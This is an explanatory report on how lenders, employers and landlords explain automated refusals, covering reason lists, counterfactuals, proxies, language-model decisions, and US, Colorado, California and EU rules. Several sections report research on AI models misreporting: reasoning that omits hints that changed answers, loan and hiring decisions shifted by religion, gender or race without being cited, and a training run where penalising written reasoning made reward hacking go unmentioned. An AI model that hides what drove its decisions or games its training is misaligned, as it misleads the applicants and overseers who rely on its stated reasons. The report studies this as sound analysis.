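Some of the changes that worked made little sense. One applicant with 99 percent utilization would have passed at 66 percent but not at 55. Another earned $4,100 a month, and the only change to income that would have helped was a cut of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had considered it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower pay. They may still be right about lenders, most of which require their models to treat such inputs consistently. Without that requirement, an applicant given a reason like "monthly income" could not be sure whether a higher or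 lower figure would help.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking each input by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval, and withholding the usual list from people who have no recourse. The ranking would be a useful supplement to a notice, but a lender could not lawfully send it in place of the principal reasons. Someone who can't qualify may still want to check the record for errors, or to stop paying for applications that will fail.

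When a decision follows fixed rules, an explanation can give a true reason for refusal that doesn't help the applicant get approved. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, which is a separate ground for refusal. A language model (the technology behind chatbots) writes an explanation that mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

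Arunkumar proves that acting on an explanation can lead to approval only if the explanation includes something changeable from every independent ground for refusal. He tested explanations from 20 language models. Of the 17,859 that fully stated at least one true ground, 37 percent would have left a person who acted on them still refused. The same could happen to a credit applicant refused automatically for a recent bankruptcy, because the lender has to name the bankruptcy but need not work out whether the applicant would also have failed the scorecard.

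### Neutral reasons and discrimination

The notice was also meant to discourage discrimination. A lender that scored national origin directly would have to list it as a reason in its letters or lie. But the lender could get a similar result with a stand-in such as length of US credit history, which recent immigrants have had little time to build. "Length of credit history" would then be a true reason, and it is a common one, so an applicant couldn't tell from the notice whether the lender chose that input to predict default or to keep immigrants out.

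A learned model can also spread a proxy over many inputs without anyone intending it. Suppose a dozen minor details, such as the kind of phone an applicant uses, each lower the scores of people born abroad by 2 points. The total reduction is 24 points, exactly how far Dana fell below the cut-off. None of these details would appear on a list like hers, where the smallest reason is worth 3 points. Grouping them would reveal their combined effect, but the lender would know to group them only if it already suspected that they belonged together.

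Counterfactuals may hide more than reason lists do. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals focus on what is easiest to change, so they might conceal that a decision depended mostly on an unchangeable trait such as race. The applicant could then believe that she had control over the outcome.

An applicant is unlikely to detect a proxy from a single letter, because the evidence usually comes from many decisions. An examiner could compare how often each reason appears on letters to different groups, then test whether the inputs behind it predict default well enough to justify their use. However, since the effects test was removed from Regulation B in 2026, a large difference between groups is not enough to establish a violation.

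### What recipients understand

Few experiments have tested how people respond to explanations of credit decisions. None of those described here used a standard US notice or followed real applicants to see whether they corrected an error or later got a loan.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, tested four kinds of explanation in an online experiment. The FCA planned for 8,860 participants, enough to detect a difference of five percentage points between groups, according to its *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). Each participant judged five credit card decisions. Two were correct, and the other three involved wrong data, too much reliance on one factor, or failure to consider a relevant one.

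The control group saw an overview of six facts about the applicant, with averages for past applicants and a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all six. A second group saw only the facts that the algorithm used, with how important each was and whether it raised or lowered the likelihood of approval. In one refusal, the only fact listed was the applicant's four debt collection accounts, which were labeled "most important" and shown as decreasing the likelihood of approval. A third group saw both kinds of information, and a fourth also saw the rule that produced the decision.

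No format was best for everything. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian finance trade association, reports that listing the data made it harder to spot incorrect inputs but easier to challenge flawed logic. This may be because a wrong figure stands out in a short list, while a longer list shows what the algorithm did not take into account. If so, standard US notices may make both tasks hard, because they are short and usually omit the figures. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) adds that participants welcomed more information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident disagreeing with it. However, a more confident applicant could still dispute the wrong thing.

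Counterfactuals have had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted loan decisions, found that people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw feature-based ones. But twelve participants complained that the feature-based explanations were hard to understand or lacked reasoning, while eight found them helpful.

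People seem to respond better when an explanation includes an action. A directive explanation recommends how to reach the required state, for example by repaying $250 a month for a year. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated directive explanations as more actionable than counterfactuals, which only describe that state. The ratings measure how useful the advice appeared, not whether it would have worked. Directive explanations also depend even more heavily on the assumptions that Barocas and colleagues criticize, because the lender has to choose the action as well as the target.

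### The case for short lists

A lender can produce a standard reason list automatically from any kind of model, without asking applicants about their circumstances or disclosing the model. The list is also quick to read. A learned model may have hundreds of inputs, and Barocas and colleagues note that an explanation suggesting changes to all of them would be overwhelming.

Standard phrases make refusals easier to compare. If three lenders all cite "proportion of card balances to credit limits", Dana has good reason to work on that first, even if their cut-offs differ. A credit counselor who knows the phrase from many other cases can help her with it, and an examiner can count how often a lender uses it. Three individually written counterfactuals, each with its own thresholds, would be harder to combine.

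Vagueness also makes a list harder to game. If Dana knew that the utilization threshold was 30 percent, she could borrow $3,000 from her brother, wait for the bureau to update her file, apply, and pay him back the next week. Her score would rise without her risk falling. If many applicants did this, low utilization would predict repayment less well, and the lender might have to refuse some people it could previously have trusted. Several detailed counterfactuals would also reveal more of the model to competitors.

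A list that only names reasons also implies less about future decisions. "Number of recent inquiries" still correctly explains why the lender refused Dana in March, even if the lender retrains its model in April. A counterfactual, which says what change would have led to approval, also describes the March decision correctly, but Dana is much more likely to read it as an offer to approve her if she makes that change.

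None of this is a good reason to leave out the applicant's own figures. The lender already has them, and they reveal very little about the model. "Card balances too high compared with limits: $4,500 of $5,000" fits on one line, includes the direction, and gives Dana figures she can check against her statements. It does not reveal the threshold, so it does little to help her game the score.

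## Decisions with no fixed list of scored factors

The usual ways of choosing reasons take for granted that a model has a fixed set of named inputs and gives each applicant one score. The two methods that the CFPB suggests also require a population of other applicants and, for one of them, a minimum passing score. Scorecards have all of these, and so do boosted trees fitted to credit bureau data. Some newer kinds of system lack one or more of them:

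| | Model reading raw bank transactions | Model using numerical summaries of text | Language model reading the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named inputs | Every transaction has a date, amount and payee, but patterns matter more than single entries | The numbers have no everyday names | Any word in the file can count |
| One score | Yes | Yes | Only if the lender derives one |
| Cut-off | Yes | Yes | Often just "approve" or "refuse" |
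| Comparison group | Past applicants | Past applicants | Past applicants, if the lender runs their files through the model |

### Patterns and numbers without names

Suppose a model reads a year of bank statements containing 1,500 transactions and refuses an applicant mainly because he spends most of his pay within three days of receiving it, some of it on betting. No single transaction led to the refusal. An attribution method that ranked transactions separately might put a $60 payment on March 14 first, even though it accounted for only a tiny share of the score difference.

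The lender can instead treat all the betting payments as a factor group, remove them and rescore the record. It also has to recompute the balances that follow each removed payment, or the model would score a statement whose balances don't match its transactions. The habit of spending soon after payday is harder to test, because it involves timing and every kind of purchase. The lender could move the purchases to later dates, but only if someone had already thought of that pattern.

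When a model uses text, its inputs may have no names. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a language model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A lender could feed the embedding of an applicant's letter about a past default into boosted trees, alongside income and debts. The Shapley calculation would still work, but it might rank "number 417" first. That would accurately identify an input the model scored, but the applicant couldn't use it.

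If the lender groups all the numbers together, the reason it gives is "information in your letter", which is accurate but vague. The lender could also collect letters with high values of number 417 and look for what they have in common. But one number can reflect several subjects, such as illness and self-employment, so any label would be partly a guess. If the lender can't find a specific reason by any method, it probably can't lawfully use the model.

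### How Regulation B would class a language model

A language model can read an applicant's whole file, including tax returns, bank statements and letters, and recommend a decision. Under Regulation B, a creditor using a credit scoring system may cite only factors the system actually scored as reasons for adverse action, while a creditor using a judgmental system must give reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Neither the regulation nor its official interpretation mentions language models.

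In the regulation's definitions, the CFPB describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must also meet four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
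- Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary.

Any system that does not qualify is a judgmental system. A general-purpose language model would be judgmental because it would fail at least the first two conditions, since its developer trained it mostly on general text and not for lending. The lender could test the model's recommendations against the repayment records of past borrowers, but that would not fix those failures. According to BankersOnline's compliance guide *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a lender may lawfully automate decisions with a judgmental system.

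However, the label may not settle which reasons the lender must give. The July 2026 edition of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains that the four conditions determine which systems may use age as a predictor. The rule about citing only scored factors applies to "a credit scoring system" and does not repeat the conditions. A mechanical system that did not meet the conditions could therefore be judgmental for questions about age and still be a scoring system for adverse-action notices.

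On that view, the test is whether a language model evaluates people mechanically and by key attributes. It is software, and a lender can apply its recommendations automatically, which favors treating it as a scoring system. But nobody has fixed the attributes, and the model does not score them separately, so it's unclear what "factors actually scored" would refer to. A lender could have the model rate income, debts and payment history out of ten. The ratings would resemble a scorecard, but the model's recommendation might not depend on them.

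The judgmental reading is hard to apply because it is unclear who the "person" is. The regulation's definition of a person includes a corporation but not software. If the person is the bank, it has arguably reviewed the whole file, and nearly any real flaw in it would do as a reason. If the person is a loan officer who accepts the recommendation after a glance, the officer may have reviewed nothing else, and "our software recommended refusal" is no more specific than "internal policy". Treating the model as the reviewer doesn't help much either, because it has processed every word, including thousands that didn't affect its recommendation.

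The lender must give accurate reasons under either reading, because the accuracy requirement applies to every kind of system. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued a circular on May 5, 2026, holding lenders that use complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. If so, the agency has restored the main conclusion of the 2022 circular that it withdrew in 2025. Every lender has to find out which facts led to a refusal, but only the rules for scoring systems suggest a way to rank those facts.

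The classification has a clearer effect on the use of age. A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", such as whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan. Even if the lender deletes the date of birth, a language model that reads the whole file will find signs of age in graduation dates and pension payments. The lender would struggle to show that the model used them only in the permitted way.

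### Removing text to see what mattered

A lender can look for the reasons by removing parts of the file and running the model again. Suppose a bakery owner's file includes the sentences "The bakery lost its largest customer in March" and "April sales were 30 percent lower than a year earlier," and the model recommends refusal. If the vendor discloses the probabilities the model assigned to the words "refuse" and "approve", the lender can compute a score by dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm, with a score above zero meaning refusal.

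| Sentences left in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 |
| Only the lost customer | 0.8 |
| Only the fall in sales | 0.9 |
| Neither | −1.2 |

Deleting either sentence alone barely changes the score, because the other contains much the same bad news. A lender that deleted one sentence at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Shapley values divide the difference of 2.2 into 1.05 for the lost customer and 1.15 for the fall in sales. People repeat themselves in letters and reports, so such overlap could easily be more common in text than in a table of inputs.

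The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the deleted text. Deleting the single word "lost" leaves a broken sentence, and the model's score for it may mean little. Replacing the whole sentence with "The bakery kept its largest customer" adds good news that was not in the file, so the score might fall much further than after a deletion. With a learned model on ordinary inputs, the lender can substitute a reference applicant's utilization, but an approved applicant's file may contain no sentence about customers to substitute.

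A method that ranks words might then highlight only fragments, such as "lost", "30" and "lower", and someone has to decide whether the reason is "loss of a major customer" or "declining sales". *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a system for small-business loans that shows such highlights to human underwriters. Its developers tuned five language models on 8,400 short financial reports. Three experts then judged the decisions and the heatmaps from SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on 70 samples, over three rounds of improvement.

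The experts' agreement scores for the weakest model, BERT-large, were all below 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Even strong agreement would have shown only that the highlighted words looked sensible. A faithful heatmap should look wrong to an expert if the model refuses people because of an irrelevant word.

It seems more promising to name a possible reason and then change everything in the file that bears on it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this approach in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) to look for hidden influences on decisions. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes concepts that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the concept more prominent and one without it, and another model screens out concepts whose versions differ in other ways. A lender could adapt this to one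 refusal by rewriting the bakery's file so that the customer stayed and sales held up. The method would still miss any factor the language model had not proposed.

### What a language model writes about a decision

A lender could instead ask a language model for the reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes two roles for the language model. It can be a translator, which puts an attribution method's ranked list of factors into words, or an autonomous explainer, which has to work out the ranking itself.

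When a language model puts a scoring model's output into words, its work is fairly easy to check. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which a scoring model had refused a loan applicant and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter from SHAP values. The letter put the applicant's predicted risk at 70 percent, against a limit of 25 percent. It gave the requested repayment period of 48 months as the strongest reason and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It also said that her credit history had counted in her favor. Every value, direction and rank in the letter matched the SHAP output.

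That letter contains much of what a standard notice leaves out. It also advises her to ask for a loan closer to 18 months, but the letter's agreement with the SHAP values can't establish that she would then qualify.

When the language model also makes the decision, there is no separate ranking to check the letter against. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models wrote for credit decisions, warns that fluency can make an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one, so readers' approval is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports that underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred the explanations of a model tuned for mortgage approvals to those of an untuned one. These readers rated clarity, appropriateness, relevance to risk and trust, none of which shows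 what determined the decision.

### Do the written reasons mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers usually add a hint to the question and see whether the answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, uses a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer, which is picked at random from those the model had not given before. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

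*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyzes a larger experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each of the 498 exam questions included one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a stated opinion, a visual pattern or information about how the grader works. In 55.4 percent of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, its working and its visible answer treated the hint differently. The rate was 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the models might have given the same wrong answers without a hint, so some cases may not be omissions.

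The divergence is generally an omission from the answer the user sees. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), models often show awareness of the hint in their working but leave it out of that answer. This would worry a regulator because an applicant would get the equivalent of the visible answer. A lender that kept the working could catch some of these omissions.

Even counting the omissions is hard. *Lie to Me* rated 69.7 percent of the responses as faithful when it used a language model as the judge, and 82.6 percent when it combined keyword matching with another model. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to someone's opinion, by 43 percentage points. In every family of models, responses were less faithful when the hints involved social pressure than when they involved rule-breaking.

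*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a model may mention a hint only while checking its finished answer, so a keyword search can wrongly count a passing remark as an acknowledgment. The argument is persuasive if a chain of thought is meant to be a true but partial account. It helps a lender less, because Regulation B's interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason, and a fact that turned an approval into a refusal will often be one.

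### Unmentioned factors in loan and hiring decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested decisions much closer to a lender's. They gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job, and 1,500 invented university applications. For each concept, they compared a model's decisions on two versions of an application that differed in that concept. They counted the concept as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped. Even a remark dismissing the concept as irrelevant counted as citing it.

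In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often when only a sentence about religion differed. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed. In one example, the model gave the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason for refusal in one version, and wrote in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each letter would look reasonable by itself, and neither would mention religion. A lender can leave religion off its application form, but a donation to a church or mosque would still appear in bank statements.

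In the hiring test, signals of gender or race shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in several models that seldom mentioned either. The shifts favored female applicants and Black applicants. One model also favored applicants who spoke better Spanish.

The evidence has limits. Across all three tasks, a third of the unmentioned effects had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero. The models cited the concept in most of the other combinations the researchers report, so stated reasons carry some information. Newer models may behave differently from these seven, which date from 2025.

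### When a penalty falls on the written reasons

If a lender's compliance staff trained a model not to write objectionable reasons, the model might still act on those reasons without stating them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training grades answers) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

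Together, these figures suggest unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where it did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

In lending, the equivalent would be to penalize a model for writing "neighborhood" in its reasons. The word might disappear from the letters while the neighborhood still affected decisions. To deal with the decision itself, a lender could remove the address from the file and test whether other details still reveal it.

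### Different answers to the same file

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce an approval in one run and a refusal in the next. Regulation B has no rule for decisions that vary in this way. If a model refuses the bakery owner in 60 runs out of 100, a full explanation of her refusal would have to include the role of chance.

The religion experiment suggests how unstable such decisions can be. Each version of an application was run only once. The reported effect and significance level imply roughly 350 flipped decisions among the 2,500 pairs, about 220 in favor of the minority-religion applicant and 130 against. A preference for minority religions can't explain the 130. Many of them, and a similar number of the 220, probably came from chance or sensitivity to small changes in wording.

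Where chance flipped the decision, the model was right not to cite religion. But it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the 350 pairs, or about 43, and there were about 90 more flips in one direction than in the other. Even if all 43 were among those 90, the model would have left religion out of about half of the decisions that religion changed.

The lender can turn off the random choice of words, though a slight rewording of the file could still change the decision. It could also run each file many times and use the share of refusals as a score, with a cut-off such as 50 percent. That would restore two of the things a reason list needs, but it would require many runs per applicant.

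Repeated runs can also help test the written reasons. Suppose the fall in sales appears as a reason in 55 of the model's 60 refusals but also comes up in 37 of its 40 approvals. That is about 92 percent of each group, so the fall doesn't explain why some runs ended in refusal.

### Extracting facts and scoring them separately

Most of these difficulties arise because one model both reads the file and decides. A lender can separate the two steps by having the language model extract named facts, which a scorecard or another readable model then scores. For the bakery, with a cut-off of 145 points, the result might be:

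| Extracted fact | Value | Points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest monthly sales compared with a year earlier | −30% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Overdrafts in the past six months | 4 | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| Time in business | 30 months | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Loan payments as a share of income | 28% | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| Total | | 115 | 150 | 35 |

The lender can now compute its reasons by subtraction, and each reason will be a factor it scored. If it records the page where the language model found each fact, it can also show the owner where the figures came from. An owner who had only two overdrafts could then point to the error. A language model could still write the letter, with an automatic check of the values and ranks like the one in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*.

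Discrimination also becomes easier to test for, because the language model is asked for something with a single right answer, such as how many overdrafts a bakery had, rather than whether the bakery deserves a loan. If the file shows four overdrafts, the lender can change the owner's name or religion in it and check that the model still extracts four.

The facts have to be concrete for this to work. If the language model extracts "business outlook: poor", it has already made much of the decision, and the scorecard only adds points for a judgment that nobody can trace. Dates, amounts and counts are safer. To set the points, the lender has to extract the same facts from old files whose outcomes it knows. It also has to have people reread a sample of the files to estimate how often the language model gets the facts wrong.

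The main drawback of a fixed list is that it can omit relevant facts. Suppose the owner signed a supply contract with a hospital in May that will replace most of the lost sales. A loan officer would want to know that, and a language model reading the whole file might take it into account, but the scorecard has no line for it. If the contract deserved 30 points, counting it would have brought her to the cut-off. The lender could add a line for signed contracts, but another applicant's file will contain something else that nobody foresaw.

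How much accuracy this loses probably depends on the kind of loan. In the mortgage study, the tuned language model came close to XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program that works from a table of inputs, but did not match it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than the tuned model. That suggests a lender may lose little accuracy by keeping a language model out of routine mortgage decisions, although newer language models could narrow the gap and XGBoost is not itself readable. The loss could be larger for small businesses, whose prospects often depend on facts that standard forms don't cover. A lender can measure the loss by running both designs on the same past applications.

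If the list can't include a relevant fact, the lender could let a refused applicant ask a loan officer to read her file. An officer who refused her again would have to give their own reasons. Once she had pointed out the hospital contract, it would be hard to defend not considering it.

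## Laws that extend the duty to other automated decisions

Employers, landlords, schools and public agencies also use software to score people, but the ECOA's duty to give principal reasons covers only credit. The FCRA notice has long been the main federal notice for someone who lost a job or an apartment this way. Colorado, California and the European Union have written broader rules, which differ most in whether a business must explain the individual decision or only describe the system behind it.

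### Rejected job applicants and tenants

An employer or landlord that rejects someone because of a consumer report, such as a criminal record check or an eviction history, must give the same basic FCRA notice as an insurer. The notice must include the reporting agency's name and the right to dispute errors, but not the reasons for the rejection. A landlord who relied on an ordinary credit score must also disclose the score and its key factors. But a specialized score that predicts unpaid rent probably falls outside the statute's definition of a credit score, as insurance scores do.

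Unlike borrowers, job applicants get a chance to point out a mistake before the decision is final. Before an employer rejects an applicant because of a report, it must send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. The statute does not fix how long the employer must then wait.

Suppose Leah applies to be a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software scores her education from her résumé and her work experience from an employment history supplied by a consumer reporting agency. It automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60 out of 100. Leah gets 41, mainly because the software counts four months of relevant experience and the employer wants twelve. The agency's report omits a job she held for 14 months, which would have raised her score to 68. The four and twelve months are from an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules by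 graduate student Kerry Thornhill.

Under the FCRA, Leah gets the report before the rejection and may notice that a job is missing, though an omission is easy to overlook when checking for false entries. She does not learn that her experience led to the rejection, how much she needed, or that software scored her. If the software had instead misread her experience from her résumé, the FCRA would probably not entitle her to any notice, because no agency would have supplied a report. She would be entitled to notice if the software vendor's score itself counted as a consumer report, but whether it does is less clear.

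### What Colorado enacted

A 2024 Colorado law on AI decisions would have required businesses to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act omits the old one's impact assessments, risk-management programs, duty of reasonable care and detailed consumer disclosures.

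The act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business, and health care providers are largely exempt except when they hire.

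A business that uses such a system has three main duties:

1. Before using it, the business must give people a clear notice that it does so. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.
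3. On request, it must explain how the person can obtain and correct the data, and must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The signed text does not require reasons for the individual outcome. Leah's employer could write: "We did not select you for an interview. An automated system scored your application, and we reject applications that score below 60." That describes the decision and the system's role without mentioning her experience. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also describes the duty as explaining the system's role.

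The act mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only in its definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them. The legislature therefore assumed that a business can find out what lowered an applicant's score, but it entitled only the reviewer to that information.

### Reasons return in the draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first formal draft on August 11 and a hearing on October 26. The office issued a revised draft on October 6.

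In the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general put the reasons back. A business would have to describe the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and could not simply cite its internal standards, a phrase that Regulation B also rules out. In some respects the draft goes further than Regulation B:

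- If a reason was an inference about the person, the business must identify the inference and the data behind it.
- If a reason was a score, the business must disclose it. In the draft's example, a tenant learns that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging property.
- If the data were incomplete, the business must list the information it would need to make a decision.

A business that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would violate the rules. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor can't produce the reasons for an individual output. The CFPB reached the same conclusion about credit models in a 2022 circular, which it later withdrew.

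The draft's sample letters set a lower standard. One tells an employee that she did not get a promotion because of her "performance evaluation scores for the past 6 years" and her score on a technical test. The draft even treats "health condition information" as specific enough. By that standard, an employer could give Leah "your employment history" as the reason. Thornhill objects that naming a category of data does not explain why it counted against someone. Leah might read "employment history" and assume that other applicants had more experience, whereas she would know at once that a job was missing if she were told that she had four months of recorded experience and needed twelve.

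The principal-reasons requirement is also open to legal challenge. The act lets the attorney general "clarify and implement" the disclosures. Its suggested topics for the rules include the data, the system's role and sector-specific examples, but not reasons, which the legislature had dropped from the 2024 version. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the legislature wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". A court could reasonably uphold the requirement or strike it down. The statute alone guarantees a rejected Coloradan only an account of the system's role, so any right to reasons depends on the final rules.

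### When a federal notice is enough

Under the act, a lender that sends a federal credit notice does not need to send a second one if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary refusal letter does not meet them, because it gives reasons but does not have to mention an automated system, its developer or human review. The lender has to add that information, or at least a brief statement that it used such a system and instructions for getting the rest.

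The August draft is easier on lenders. A notice under the ECOA or the FCRA would satisfy the Colorado duty if the lender sent it within 30 days of the decision and it explained the person's Colorado rights and how to get information about the system and its data. The lender would not have to describe the system's role. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, welcomed these standards. A lender could apparently still withhold its reasons until the applicant asked for them, as the ECOA allows.

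The draft applies the same rule to employers, with the odd result that an employer that uses a consumer report does not have to give reasons. In one of the draft's examples, an employer's system uses consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer sends the other 77 FCRA notices, which contain no reasons, adds the information about the system and their rights, and owes them nothing more. Leah's employer also used a consumer report, so it would not have to give her reasons either. If it had taken her experience from her résumé instead, it would have had to state the principal reasons. With the consumer report, she would at least receive a copy, but she would have to work out what in it had mattered.

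### Disputes over the Colorado rules

Businesses have objected to several parts of the October draft, including its presumption that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A business could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That's true, but only the employer has the evidence of how the recruiter decided, so a presumption that the employer can rebut seems fairer than expecting Leah to prove what influenced a recruiter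 she never met.

The October draft also requires businesses to identify their sources of data by name, including data brokers and any sources further upstream. The Chamber wants businesses to disclose categories such as "public records" instead, and argues that tracing every source is impossible for some of them. Leah needs the source's name so she can ask it to add her missing job. The Chamber's objection is stronger for sources further upstream, because an employer may have no contract with them and no practical way to identify them.

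The draft gives people access to their final scores. The Chamber opposes this because competitors or fraudsters might use the scores to reconstruct a model. Leah could learn that she scored 41, but the act does not let her demand that the score itself be corrected. She would have to correct the employment record and then ask a person to reconsider.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, if the attorney general considers a violation fixable, the business generally gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time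 position, which is very little for a law covering most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state. In October, the privacy group EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but warned that they would still let businesses evade responsibility.

### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act but apply to fewer businesses and systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the regulations cover a business only if it meets one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The system must also make the decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to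 change the decision.

If a recruiter who meets California's test reads every low-scoring application before rejecting it, the employer has no duties under the California rules. In Colorado, the employer must still give the notices if the score affected the recruiter's decision.

Leah's employer rejects low scorers automatically, so in California it would have to notify her before or when it collected her data. The notice would describe the categories of information that affect the score and how the employer uses the score. After the rejection, she would get an explanation only if she asked for one. She could then learn her score, how the software processed her information to produce it, and how the employer used the result. A good explanation would reveal the four months of experience, but the rules require a description of the processing, not a ranked list of reasons.

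She might not get even that, because the information about her experience came from a consumer report. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt, and California's privacy law excludes many uses of consumer reports that the FCRA already regulates. The employer could therefore argue that it does not have to explain the part of the score that led to her rejection.

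California generally requires a business to let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Leah's employer would probably claim this exemption.

### The EU ruling on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The EU Court of Justice largely answered the question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by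 Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her own data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a US list of principal reasons.

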